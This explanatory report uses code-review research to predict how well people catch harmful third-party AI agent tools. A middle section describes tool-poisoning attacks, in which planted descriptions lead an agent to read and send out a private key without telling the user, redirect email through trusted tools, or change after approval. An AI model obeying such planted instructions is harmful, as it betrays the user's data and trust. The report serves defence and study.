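# What code review research predicts about human approval of third-party AI agent tools

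## Agent tools, their manifests and the people who approve them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions as well as writing text. It can read files, search the web, send messages and change records. The model does these things through tools, which are functions that other software runs at the model's request. Agent developers write some tools themselves, but tens of thousands more come from outside developers whom the agent's user has never met. A common safeguard against harmful tools is to have a person read a description of each tool and then allow or refuse it. Programmers have long reviewed source code in a similar way, and researchers have measured what those reviewers catch and miss. There is no comparable body of research on the approval of agent tools, since the main standard for connecting them dates only from November 2024. Code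 review research is therefore a natural source of predictions about how much protection a person's approval provides.

### How an agent finds and uses a tool

That standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools. The host, or more loosely the client, is the application in which the user works, such as a coding assistant or chat program. It runs the model and connects it to servers.

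The *Tools* section of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026) defines the sequence of messages. When the client connects, it requests a list of tools, and the server returns one. The client puts the names, descriptions and input formats from that list into the text that the model reads. When the user makes a request, the model picks a tool based on its description, without seeing the tool's code, and fills in the inputs. The client forwards this call to the server, which runs the code and sends back a result for the model to read.

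A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a task. It does not need a server.

Users find both kinds of add-on in registries, public catalogues where developers publish them. According to *The MCP Registry*, the Model Context Protocol's own guide, the official MCP registry holds only listings. Each listing gives a unique name, a short description, where to find the program and how to start it. The code is stored elsewhere, in a general package store or on the publisher's own machines. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted 29,242 GitHub repositories listed in this registry.

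A tool's manifest is the text and structured data that the tool publishes about itself. Here is an invented one, in the format that MCP uses:

```json
{
  "name": "find_receipt",
  "title": "Receipt Finder",
  "description": "Finds receipts in the user's documents folder by shop, date or amount. Use it when the user asks about a past purchase.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
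      "query": { "type": "string", "description": "Shop, date or amount" },
      "note": { "type": "string", "description": "Optional background for the search" }
    },
    "required": ["query"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true, "openWorldHint": false }
}
```

The tool description explains in natural language what the tool does and when the model should use it. The input schema lists what the model must or may supply, here a search query and an optional note. The annotations are the author's own risk labels. Here the author declares that the tool changes nothing and does not reach outside a closed set of data. Some other systems have manifests that request named permissions, as phone apps do. An MCP tool definition has no field for permissions, and what the tool can access depends on the files and passwords that the user gives its server.

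Nothing guarantees that the annotations are true. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explained in a blog post that every annotation is only a hint, and that a server labelled read-only can delete files anyway. A tool without annotations counts as potentially destructive by default.

### Three points of approval

A person can judge a tool when a registry considers listing it, when somebody installs it, or when the agent is about to call it. The person sees different material at each stage.

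Registries differ in how much they check the tools they list. *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* advises users of the Model Context Protocol's official registry to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The registry's maintainers remove malware, spam and illegal content, but not servers with security vulnerabilities. ClawHub, a registry for the agent OpenClaw, is open to any publisher, though OpenClaw describes upload gates, automated checks, user reports and moderators who can act on them. Anthropic scans each server that developers submit to its directory and by default lists it as a "Community" connector. Reviewers test each of a server's tools only if an automated assessment selects the server for "Verified" review. Many tools can therefore enter a catalogue before anyone has read their manifests.

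When registry staff review a tool, they may have more information than anyone later in the approval chain. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* call for a verified publisher, a privacy policy, test prompts with expected responses, a written justification of each tool's annotations, and a working login if the server needs one. OpenAI also stores a snapshot of the manifests. The required items do not include source code, so a reviewer at OpenAI can try the tool and read its manifest but has to infer the rest. OpenAI may run the checks automatically or manually.

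The person who approves a tool at installation is a user, or an administrator acting for a whole organisation. This person sees the listing and perhaps a scanner's verdict. For one package of maintenance skills, ClawHub displays a summary that describes the commands as powerful but disclosed and advises installing "only if you are comfortable giving an agent maintainer-level access". Under the Model Context Protocol's security requirements, a client that offers one-click installation of a server on the user's own computer must display the exact command it will run, without truncation. This helps the user spot a tampered command, but the command only identifies a program and its settings. The descriptions that the model will read arrive once the program is running. Yet most clients treat installation as the signal of trust and draw no finer distinctions afterwards, the protocol's maintainers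 wrote in March 2026.

A person's last chance to stop a tool comes each time it is called. According to the specification, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a call, and in technical standards "should" is a recommendation. Yao and colleagues traced what happens by default in 41 popular open-source clients and developer toolkits. Seven prompt the user before ordinary calls. Thirty-two have no approval step, including 16 of the 25 finished applications and all 16 toolkits. One of the remaining two decides from the tool's annotations and the other leaves the decision to a language model.

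Those counts depend on which software is included, partly because a toolkit's makers may expect the application developer to add approval. Yao and colleagues found no enforced approval in 60.7% of pairings of a destructive tool with an application, and that share fell to 47.5% when they added seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor. The drop implies that those seven almost always have an approval step. Servers seldom make up for a client without one, since the team estimates that 90% of destructive tools in the registry have no confirmation step of their own.

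Users who get an approval prompt can commonly choose between "Allow Once" and "Always Allow" (Li and Feng, 2026, *Options, Not Clicks*). Choosing "Always Allow" turns a judgement about one action into a standing permission for the tool, including for later calls with quite different inputs.

The approval prompt may also omit information the user needs. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested seven clients in November 2025 and rated how fully each displayed a tool call's inputs. Only Cline, a coding assistant, was rated high. Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Continue and Gemini CLI were rated partial, and Cursor and Langflow low. They also report that users of Cline and Claude Desktop have to scroll horizontally to see all of a long value. Users typically don't see the full tool description when approving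 a call either, though Cline and Claude's command-line client show it on a configuration page during setup. These clients change quickly, and some will have improved since. As of March 2026, though, the standard's maintainers knew of no client that displayed a tool's annotations in its approval prompts.

### Poisoned descriptions and later changes

Two kinds of attack show why it matters what an approver sees. In the first, which the security company Invariant Labs named "tool poisoning" on 1 April 2025, an attacker places instructions in a tool description that turn the agent against its user. The company's *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrated this with a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions for the model to read a private key and a settings file and pass their contents along in a spare text input, without mentioning this to the user.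 Cursor's agent complied. Cursor asked the user to confirm, but its dialog showed a simplified tool name and, even when expanded, did not show the full input containing the stolen key. The optional `note` field of the Receipt Finder above could be used to carry stolen data in the same way.

Poisoned text can be less blatant. *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weather tool whose description gains a request to "include relevant user context for accuracy". A conscientious reviewer could read that as a sensible feature. In the paper's experiments, manipulated descriptions led to unsafe tool calls in up to 36% of trials without defences, so models often resist, but not reliably. Yao and colleagues also found uneven resistance when they planted instructions in a tool's output instead of its description. One of five low-cost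 models never carried out the unwanted deletion, while the other four did so in 479 of 960 runs.

The security firm Trail of Bits pointed out that a tool's description enters the model's working text as soon as the client connects, before there is any call to approve. The firm's *Jumping the line* describes a malicious tool that the agent never has to use, because its description changes how the model uses other, trusted tools. Invariant Labs had already shown that one server's description could cause an agent to send all email to an attacker's address through a trusted mail tool. A user asked to approve that email would have seen a familiar tool, and the wrong recipient would have been the only sign of trouble. Approval at each call can still stop such an action, but only if the person notices an unusual value in a call to a tool they trust.

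A post-approval change is any change to a tool after a person has accepted it. The second attack is a malicious post-approval change, which security researchers call a "rug pull". It doesn't require deceiving anyone at the moment of approval. The MCP specification allows a server's list of tools to change over time and recommends that the server notify clients when it does. Honest developers use this to fix bugs, but an attacker can publish a harmless manifest, wait for people to install the tool and then rewrite the description. One remedy is content binding, which cancels an approval when the approved text changes.

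A tool's behavior depends on its server's program as well as its manifest. OpenAI periodically compares each published tool's manifest with the current one and holds back a changed definition until it passes automated checks. But it keeps no copy of the server's program, which stays on the developer's machines, and it acknowledges that server changes take effect before a scan can discover them. The Receipt Finder could therefore start uploading receipts without any change to its manifest.

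### How a manifest differs from a code change

In modern code review, one or more colleagues read a proposed change to a program before it joins the shared code. The reviewer usually works in a web tool such as GitHub or Gerrit, which shows the added and removed lines beside the author's explanation and the results of automated tests. The reviewer comments, the author revises, and at some point the reviewer approves. The practice is called "modern" to distinguish it from the formal inspections that Michael Fagan developed at IBM in the 1970s, in which a team met to go through code by a fixed procedure. Modern review is lighter and largely lets reviewers decide how closely to read. Approving a tool is broadly the same act, because a person looks at text from someone else and decides whether to accept it.

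Approving a manifest differs from reviewing code in ways that can make the task easier or harder. A manifest is short enough that anyone can read the Receipt Finder's in under a minute, which should make it easier to check than a code change, which may run to hundreds of lines across several files. But this advantage shrinks because a user who installs a server accepts all of its tools at once. Yao and colleagues found 16,711 tools in a sample of 1,000 repositories, or about 17 per repository.

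A description is also prose addressed to a model. A patient reviewer can work out what a line of code will do, because code has fixed rules of meaning, but has no way to calculate how an English sentence will affect a language model. The effect also varies between models. Reviewers cannot reject every instruction, because good descriptions contain them ("Use it when the user asks about a past purchase"). Anthropic's rules for directory listings allow a description to state what a tool does and when to invoke it, but not to interfere with other tools, carry hidden instructions or direct behaviour unrelated to the tool's function. These rules still leave much to the reviewer's judgement, such as whether the weather tool's request for "relevant user context" is related to its function.

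Code changes commonly come with tests that a machine has already run, but manifests do not. The test prompts that OpenAI requires are the closest equivalent, but they check whether the tool does its advertised job, and a poisoned tool may still do that job well.

Reviewers inside a company or an established project often know the author, can ask about a puzzling line, and will meet the author again. The approver of a third-party tool has only a name on a listing. The official registry verifies that the publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in that name, which makes impersonation harder but does not show what the publisher intends.

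The last difference is probably the most damaging. A code reviewer reads the code that will run, whereas a tool's approver reads a manifest, which describes the code and may be inaccurate. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an automated checker built on a language model to compare 19,200 tool descriptions from 2,214 servers with their code. The checker classed 9.93% as inconsistent. Most of these misdescribed the tool's function, usually by overstating what the code did, which is annoying but seldom dangerous. The category that matters to an approver is undeclared side effects, such as a weather tool also storing the user's queries and reporting them to an analytics service. Carelessness can cause such a gap as easily as malice, and an approver can't detect it from the manifest alone. Skills partly avoid this problem because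 the agent follows the same written instructions that the approver reads, but any scripts they include can still do things the approver hasn't been told about.

### Measuring an approver

Two rates describe how well a reviewer or scanner separates harmful tools from harmless ones. The hit rate is the share of harmful tools that the reviewer rejects or the scanner flags. Engineers also call a scanner's hit rate its sensitivity. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless tools that the reviewer rejects or the scanner flags. The base rate is the share of all tools under review that are harmful.

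Suppose a reviewer judges 1,000 tools, 20 of them harmful, a base rate of 2%. She rejects 15 of the 20 harmful tools, a hit rate of 75%, and 49 of the 980 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 5%. Only 15 of her 64 rejections, or 23%, are of harmful tools, and 5 of the 936 tools she approves are harmful. If the base rate falls to 0.2% and her skill stays the same, she rejects on average 1.5 harmful tools and about 50 harmless ones, so roughly 3% of her rejections are justified.

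The share of correct decisions is a poor substitute for these figures. A reviewer who approved everything in the first pile without reading it would be right 98% of the time but have a hit rate of zero.

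## Experiments on what code reviewers notice

A reviewer's hit rate is hard to measure in ordinary work because nobody knows which flaws everyone missed. Researchers therefore write a code change with a known defect, ask programmers to review it, and count how many report the defect. If they vary one condition between groups, such as the instructions or the order of the files, they can also see whether it affects the hit rate. Most of these experiments don't count false alarms, so they measure only one of the two rates that describe an approver.

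### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 volunteers, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional programming experience, to review about 140 lines of Java that managed employees' holidays. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of two versions of the code, both of which accepted user input without checking it. In the SQL injection version, the program inserted whatever the user typed as an employee number into a database command, so a user could type part of a command and the database would run it. In the holiday-purchase version, an employee could buy a negative number of extra days and receive a credit instead of a charge. The researchers did not mention security beforehand.

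Of the 80 people who reviewed the SQL injection version, 52 (65%) reported the flaw. Only 14 of the 66 people (21%) who reviewed the holiday-purchase version reported its flaw. Both flaws come from the same omission, and the code shown was enough to reveal either. But SQL injection is a textbook attack that many programmers have met before. Nobody teaches the trick of buying a negative number of holidays, so reviewers of that version had to work out for themselves what an attacker might type.

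Carelessness doesn't explain the result well. Both versions also contained an ordinary programming error, and the 76 participants who found it were not significantly more likely to find the security flaw. Years of professional experience made no significant difference either. Participants did better if they reviewed code often or habitually thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own.

The researchers then told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Thirteen of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection now found it, but only seven of the 52 who had missed the holiday-purchase flaw did. In total, 60 of the 146 participants never found the vulnerability, 45 of them in the holiday-purchase group. Eight participants said they had mistaken the ordinary programming error for the vulnerability.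 Those who found the SQL injection on the second attempt most often explained that they had needed a reminder to think about security.

Some of the 20 late discoveries may have come from the extra time rather than the warning. Everyone who got the warning also read the code a second time, and the experiment had no group that read it twice without a warning.

### Asking reviewers to look for security flaws

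A year later, in *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by giving groups of reviewers different instructions before their first and only reading. Their 150 volunteers reviewed 160 lines of Java that registered users for a web service. The code had two security flaws. It wrote the user's private details to an error log when a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, a method attackers have long been able to break. One group received no special instructions. The other three learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. Two of those three also had to work through a checklist, one with 22 items adapted from a widely used industry guide and the other with only the seven items relevant to this code.

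| Instructions | Participants | Found the leaking error log | Found the weak password protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Look for security issues, with 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Look for security issues, with 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues say the instruction increased the probability of detection eightfold, but their figure is an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio exaggerates the ratio of probabilities when the event is common. Across both flaws, participants given any security instruction spotted 54% of them, and those given none spotted 12%. Detection was therefore about four and a half times as likely with an instruction, which is still a large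 effect for a few sentences of text.

Better judgement may not explain all of the improvement, though. Someone who has just read that the researchers care about security will probably report more suspicions of every kind, including mistaken ones. The study scored only whether participants found the two planted flaws, so it can't distinguish closer reading from a greater readiness to object. This matters for a registry, where nearly all the tools under review may be harmless and each mistaken objection wastes somebody's time.

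The checklists produced no improvement that the researchers could distinguish from chance. A modest benefit is still possible, because the short checklist's seven-point advantage in the last column has a margin of error of about 21 points either way. A large benefit looks unlikely, especially since the figures for the error log are the same in all three groups. Length was not the only problem, because the tailored checklist had only seven items and two of the flaws it listed were present in the code.

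The participants' comments suggest a better explanation. A checklist can remind a reviewer to consider how a program protects passwords, but the reviewer still has to know that MD5 is weak. One participant who had the checklist and missed the flaw wrote, "I estimated during the review that it was a good choice." Others ignored the checklist or looked at it only after finishing. Of the 76 people with a checklist, 32 considered it helpful. Some of them may be right, since several said they went back to the error log because of an item on the list, but the checklist groups as a whole did no better than the group without one.

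Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, surveyed 182 people who review code, 105 of whom said they developed security-sensitive software. When asked what kinds of issues they focused on, only nine mentioned security. After the survey raised the subject, 111 said they always considered it. Some of them were surely giving the respectable answer. But the experiments also fit the explanation that reviewers know and care about security but focus on whether the code works and is easy to maintain, which would explain why even experienced programmers need to be told to look for security flaws.

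Reviewers miss many security flaws even when told to look for them. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) hired reviewers to search a web application for vulnerabilities and found that the reviewers were relatively ineffective (*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*). The researchers argued that several people may have to inspect the same code to find a vulnerability, which can make manual review too expensive to be practical.

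If each reviewer has a 46% chance of spotting the leaking error log, two reviewers together have a 71% chance and three have an 84% chance, provided that their chances are independent. They often won't be independent, because reviewers can share a blind spot. Most of the reviewers whose code had the holiday-purchase flaw missed it even when they knew that something was wrong, and adding a second reviewer with the same blind spot helps little.

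### Earlier comments and AI reviews

On most code review platforms, reviewers can see what earlier reviewers wrote. Those comments could distract them through availability bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested this with 85 developers, who did a code review and a separate psychological test, which showed that 70% of them were prone to the bias.

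In the review itself, however, participants who saw an existing comment about one type of bug were no worse at finding other types. If the comment pointed out a type that reviewers don't normally consider, they were more likely to find another bug of that type elsewhere in the code. Comments about familiar types had no such effect. One example of an unusual problem thus seems to work as a reminder, much like the security instruction but narrower.

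Giving reviewers a complete review written by a language model had a less welcome effect. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted 48 issues in 12 small programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. The issues ranged from confusing structure and wrong documentation to faulty logic. Each developer reviewed up to three different programs, one from scratch, one starting from a review by GPT-4, and one starting from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers wrote this last review themselves but presented it as automatically generated.

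Developers who started from GPT-4's review found a median of 50% of the planted issues, the same as developers who worked alone. They reported more issues in total, an average of 11.8 against 7.7, but independent judges rated most of the additional issues as less severe. Starting from GPT-4's review did not save time or raise developers' confidence, which they rated from 1 to 5 after each task.

This is odd, because GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and developers working alone found about half. If the developers given GPT-4's reviews had kept its issues and found half of the rest, they would have reported about 70% in total, assuming the issues GPT-4 missed were no harder to find. Instead, they mostly stayed with the lines GPT-4 had commented on and added little of their own. Tufano and colleagues suggest withholding the automatic review until the human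 reviewer has submitted comments.

With the complete list, by contrast, developers usually reported all the planted issues, though again they saved no time and felt no more confident. The number of issues they reported therefore depended largely on the quality of the list. Far stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so a reviewer today may well receive a list closer to the complete one. Reviewers would then report more issues, but mostly because the software had found them. The experiment can't show how well people reject a plausible but false finding, because every item on the complete list was true.

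More recent evidence from workplaces is mixed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark study of AI systems that review code, cites the experiment by Tufano and colleagues as a reason not to trust AI reviews too much. It also cites an industrial study of 4,335 proposed code changes, in which developers acted on many automated comments but complained that others were wrong or irrelevant. Changes also took longer to complete on average.

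Labels take less work to produce than reviews, but they only mark code as needing care and don't identify what is wrong with it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used an eye tracker to study how readers respond to such labels. The researchers gave 32 software practitioners four Python files, averaging 77 lines, and up to ten minutes to read each one. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. They swapped the labels between participants, so that some people read a passage with a label and others read the same passage without one.

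Participants looked longer at labelled passages. The increase reached 60%, or 15 seconds, for a complicated passage of 25 lines and was negligible for very short ones. Short jumps between the points where the eyes rest indicate close, line-by-line reading, and long jumps suggest skimming. Many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye jumps were just as long as before, so this measure gave no sign of closer reading.

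Khojah and colleagues did not score whether participants found the faults in the files, so the extra time may still have been useful. They cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which people who looked longer at faulty code also tended to find more bugs. A gap between how careful people intend to be and how careful they are could also matter outside code review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) mentions the same experiment in examining how programmers respond to agents' permission requests.

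Fourteen participants also used the request given to the AI tool, which the label displayed. Some of them treated it as a specification and looked back and forth between it and the code to see whether they matched. This is a sensible way to review, but a person approving a tool rarely has the code to compare.

### Position and length

Review tools usually list changed files alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether reviewers are less likely to find a bug in the last file than in the first. They wrote a change of five short Java files, with one bug in the first file and another in the last. For half of the experiment, they swapped the bugs' positions by renaming the files. One bug denied customers at membership level 2 the 10% discount described in the documentation. The other was a missing line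 that made the program double the shipping cost for British customers. The 106 participants did not know that the researchers had planted bugs.

When the discount bug was in the first file, 34 of 56 participants (61%) found it, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it was in the last. The shipping bug showed a weaker tendency in the same direction (52% in the first file, 43% in the last), but chance could easily account for that difference. Fregnan and colleagues therefore showed that position can matter a good deal for one kind of bug and perhaps hardly at all for another, though some later papers quote the discount result as if it applied to bugs in general. To find the discount bug, a reader had to compare a condition in the code with the comment above it. People may abandon that kind of patient checking first, but two bugs are too few to confirm this.

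On average, the first file was visible on participants' screens for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet almost three quarters of participants said that the position of the discount bug had not influenced whether they found it.

One possible cause is declining attention, and another is limited working memory, the mental store that holds information during a task. Fregnan and colleagues describe a controlled experiment from 2019 in which Tobias Baum, Kurt Schneider and Alberto Bacchelli compared reviewers' working memory with their success at finding defects. Reviewers with greater working memory were better at finding delocalised defects, which can be detected only by combining information from separate parts of the code. The link was weak for other defects. A longer change gives reviewers more to keep in mind and more places across which a defect can be spread, so delocalised defects should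 be the ones that become hardest to find as changes get longer.

None of these experiments varied length alone. Tufano and colleagues used programs ranging from 75 to 528 lines. Developers had the least success with the two programs that were longest overall, and for one of these the difference from the reference program was statistically significant. Length may explain this, but the programs also differed in subject and in the issues planted in them.

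Outside the laboratory, *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined a larger sample of 330,343 code changes from 182 open-source projects. Each additional file in a change reduced the odds that reviewers would comment on any particular file by about 8.7%. If that rate holds, ten additional files would reduce the odds by about 60%.

The effect on quality was much smaller. Of the files at the top of the list, 56.7% later needed a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of files in thirtieth place. A file's alphabetical position is also correlated with its contents, so even this small gap may have other causes. Changes of around ten files had the fewest later bug fixes, and both very small and very large changes had more. Files with more comments did not need fewer fixes afterwards, perhaps because difficult files attract both comments and bugs. The records are stronger evidence that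 attention falls in long reviews than that quality falls as a result, and they don't separate security flaws from other bugs.

### Limits of the experiments

No participant in any of these experiments faced an adversary. The flaws imitated honest mistakes, and the researchers chose them to be detectable. Someone who poisons a tool description can write several versions, show them to friends and publish the one that nobody objects to. For this reason alone, the hit rates above look optimistic for deliberate attacks.

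The participants were also unusually willing. In the two experiments on security flaws and the one on file position, only about three in ten people who opened the study's web page were included in the results. The rest left early or failed checks on whether they had taken the task seriously. Those who remained had volunteered in return for a five-dollar donation to charity, and each did a single review rather than dozens in a week. On the other hand, they had no responsibility for the code and couldn't ask its author questions. Braz and colleagues acknowledge that people may pay closer attention when a mistake has consequences.

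Flaws were also far more common than in real work. Every change in the security experiments contained at least one, whereas a registry reviewer may read hundreds of manifests before reaching a malicious one. People can be less likely to notice a target because it is rare, and an experiment that shows every participant a flaw within an hour can't measure that effect.

Detection rates also depend heavily on the choice of flaw. Without a security instruction, between 3% and 65% of participants found a given vulnerability. The differences between groups within each experiment are more trustworthy, because both groups reviewed the same code or, for the two input-checking flaws, nearly the same code. These differences, rather than the rates themselves, can reasonably be applied to tool manifests.

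### Predictions for tool manifests

A user who sees a tool's name, its description and a button marked "Allow" is in much the same position as a reviewer without a security instruction. Most such users will probably miss most poisoned descriptions, except those that resemble an attack they already know. The adding tool that Invariant Labs built, with its instruction to read a private key, would alarm many programmers because they would recognise the danger, as they did with SQL injection. The weather tool that requests "relevant user context" is more like the purchase of negative holidays, since its wording seems harmless until the user thinks about where the information could go. Users who have never programmed will recognise fewer attacks of either sort. This prediction could be too pessimistic if the approval prompt itself makes people think of security, which a routine code review apparently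 does not.

A specific question, such as "Does this description tell the assistant to collect or send anything that the task doesn't need?", should help because it directs attention to the possible harm, as the instruction in the 2022 experiment did. It would probably raise detection a lot from a low starting point, but a substantial share of attacks would still get through and people would object to more harmless tools. The experiments give less support for asking many such questions, since even a checklist tailored to the code added no clear benefit. However, the checklist failed partly because participants lacked technical knowledge. Judging whether a weather service needs somebody's personal details requires less of that knowledge, so a well-chosen question might work better for manifests than for code. An example of an unusual attack could also help, judging by Spadini and colleagues'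 result.

If a scanner's report appears next to the manifest, people will probably concentrate on its findings, accept most of them, and discover few other problems. If the report has no findings, they may see little reason to read the manifest at all, although none of the experiments tested this case.

Readers will probably pay less attention to text that comes late or runs long. An average server comes with about 17 tools, and more readers will probably miss a harmful sentence in the last description than the same sentence in the first, particularly if they have to compare it with something else to see the harm. Attacks split between tools will probably be the hardest to catch. For example, a description in one server might change how the agent uses a trusted mail tool from another. To catch this, a reader has to remember one tool's instructions while judging what a different tool does.

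## What project records show about review load and missed vulnerabilities

Working programmers regularly review code for software in real use, alongside their other work. Their review tools store each proposed change with its comments, revisions, approvals and dates, and many open-source projects publish these records. Researchers can therefore follow thousands of reviews over several years and see what happens when reviewers get more code to read, which a single experimental session can't show.

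### Why archives rarely yield a hit rate

An archive contains only the flaws that somebody noticed, during the review or later, so the total is unknown. For example, *A security perspective on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016) collected 71 security issues that reviewers caught and 114 that they missed in Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based. The paper's methods and results are clear about which count is which, although the wording of its abstract suggests the reverse.

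The 71 caught issues are 38% of the 185 total, but this is not the share of security issues that Chromium's reviewers catch, because the researchers found the caught and missed issues through separate searches. To find caught issues, they searched review comments for words such as "overflow" and "password", read the 9,765 comments that matched, and kept those that had led to a fix. To find missed issues, they started from a public list of vulnerabilities for 2015 and traced the faulty lines back to the reviews that had approved them.

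The keyword search probably left out most of the caught issues. The researchers also read a random sample of 1,155 of the 60,655 comments that reviewers wrote in 2014, and 11 of the sampled comments, about 1%, raised a security issue. At that rate, the full set would contain nearly 600 such comments, eight times as many as the keyword search found. This estimate is weak because it rests on only 11 comments, and several comments can concern the same issue. Still, the 38% depends on how thoroughly the researchers searched for each group.

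A larger study, *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023), also doesn't measure how many defects reviewers missed. Yu, Fu and colleagues collected 432,585 review comments from OpenStack, which runs cloud services, and Qt, a toolkit for building graphical applications. They used keywords to select 20,995 comments, read them, and found that 614 identified a security defect. That is 2.9% of the comments they read and 0.14% of all comments. The second figure may be too low, because a reviewer can describe a security defect without using any of the keywords.

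*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reported that only about 15% of reviewers' comments at Microsoft point to a possible defect. Readers often mistake this figure for a detection rate, but *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a blog post on Entropic Thoughts, argues that it doesn't measure how many defects reviewers detect. Suppose a reviewer writes 13 comments on a change, of which two identify different defects and 11 are about names and layout. About 15% of her comments point to a defect, whether the change has two defects and she found them all, or it has 20 and she found 10% of them.

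The same caution applies to *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* by Mäntylä and Lassenius, which found that 75% of the defects discovered in 32 industrial and student reviews did not affect the software's visible behavior. Fixing them made the code easier to understand and change. This supports the idea that reviewers concentrate on maintainability, but it doesn't show what they overlooked.

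### Flaws that reviewers tend to catch or miss

Archives are more useful for comparing reviews with each other. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, used a case-control design, which medical researchers use to compare people who have a disease with similar people who don't. Paul and colleagues compared 516 reviews that had caught a vulnerability with 374 that had let one through. All came from Chromium OS, an open-source operating system related to the browser. Some types of flaw turned up almost entirely in one group:

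| Type of flaw | Caught in review | Missed in review |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release memory or another resource | 71 | 4 |
| Parts of a program interfering with each other through bad timing | 73 | 10 |
| Failure to check input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty control over who may do what | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

Reviewers could recognise most of the commonly caught flaws from a few lines of code. For instance, they could learn to look for the names of dangerous functions. They would have had to run the program or understand much more of it to find the commonly missed flaws.

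The real contrast is probably smaller, though. The keywords that the researchers used to find caught flaws included the names of several dangerous functions, but there was no group of keywords for unchecked input. A dangerous function that reviewers missed also entered the data only if somebody later reported it as a security bug. The two Chromium studies disagree about errors in handling blocks of memory. Paul and colleagues counted 42 caught and 16 missed, while di Biase and colleagues counted six caught and 18 missed. But both studies found more missed than caught flaws involving unchecked input or the use of memory after its release, so these results are more trustworthy.

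Developers don't always fix the flaws that reviewers notice. In the OpenStack and Qt projects, reviewers raised 539 of the 614 security defects, and developers resolved 355 of those (66%). They resolved 81% when the reviewer proposed a specific solution and 60% when the reviewer only pointed out the problem. The most common stated reason for leaving a defect unresolved was that it wasn't worth fixing at the time. A user who notices something odd in a tool description may likewise decide that the tool is useful enough to install anyway.

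### Reviewers' experience and workload

Paul and colleagues also built a statistical model to identify which features of a review were associated with catching a vulnerability. The strongest predictor was the number of folders the change affected. The odds of detection fell by about 24% with each additional folder, which fits the laboratory evidence that reviewers struggle with long changes. The odds were 4.55 times as high for bug fixes, perhaps because that label made reviewers more alert. Reviewers also did better if they had done a large share of the file's earlier reviews or had often exchanged reviews with the change's author.

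The number of reviewers made no detectable difference. Di Biase and colleagues had tentatively recommended more than two, because 55% of the caught issues in their sample came from reviews with more than two reviewers. However, they did not report what share of the reviews that missed an issue had more than two, so 55% may be the usual share for Chromium reviews.

The more reviews someone had done before, the less likely they were to catch a vulnerability. Paul and colleagues offer three possible explanations: frequent reviewers become tired and less careful, they have less time for each review, or finding vulnerabilities takes special skills that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach. They recommend that managers watch for "review fatigue", but their data can't distinguish between these explanations. They counted all the reviews a person had ever done in the project, not the number that week,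 so a veteran with a light schedule can have a higher count than an overloaded newcomer. Projects may also give veterans the most difficult changes, which could lead them to miss more vulnerabilities.

### Where the advice on size and speed comes from

Programmers often hear that they should review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, no faster than 500 lines an hour, and for no longer than about an hour. This advice comes from a study by SmartBear, a company that sells review software, of 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco. The study ended in May 2006, and SmartBear summarised it in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*.

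SmartBear measured defect density, the number of defects that reviewers found per 1,000 lines. Density fell steeply in changes of more than 200 lines, which the company took to mean that reviewers became less effective. But dividing by length produces some of this pattern. One defect in a change of 20 lines gives a density of 50, while one defect in 400 lines gives 2.5. Long changes may also contain more routine code with fewer defects. Since nobody knew how many defects were present, a low density could mean either a poor review or good code.

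The one-hour limit has even less direct support. The summary derives it by dividing the maximum of 400 lines by the maximum rate of 400 lines an hour. It also refers to other studies in which concentration declined after 60 to 90 minutes.

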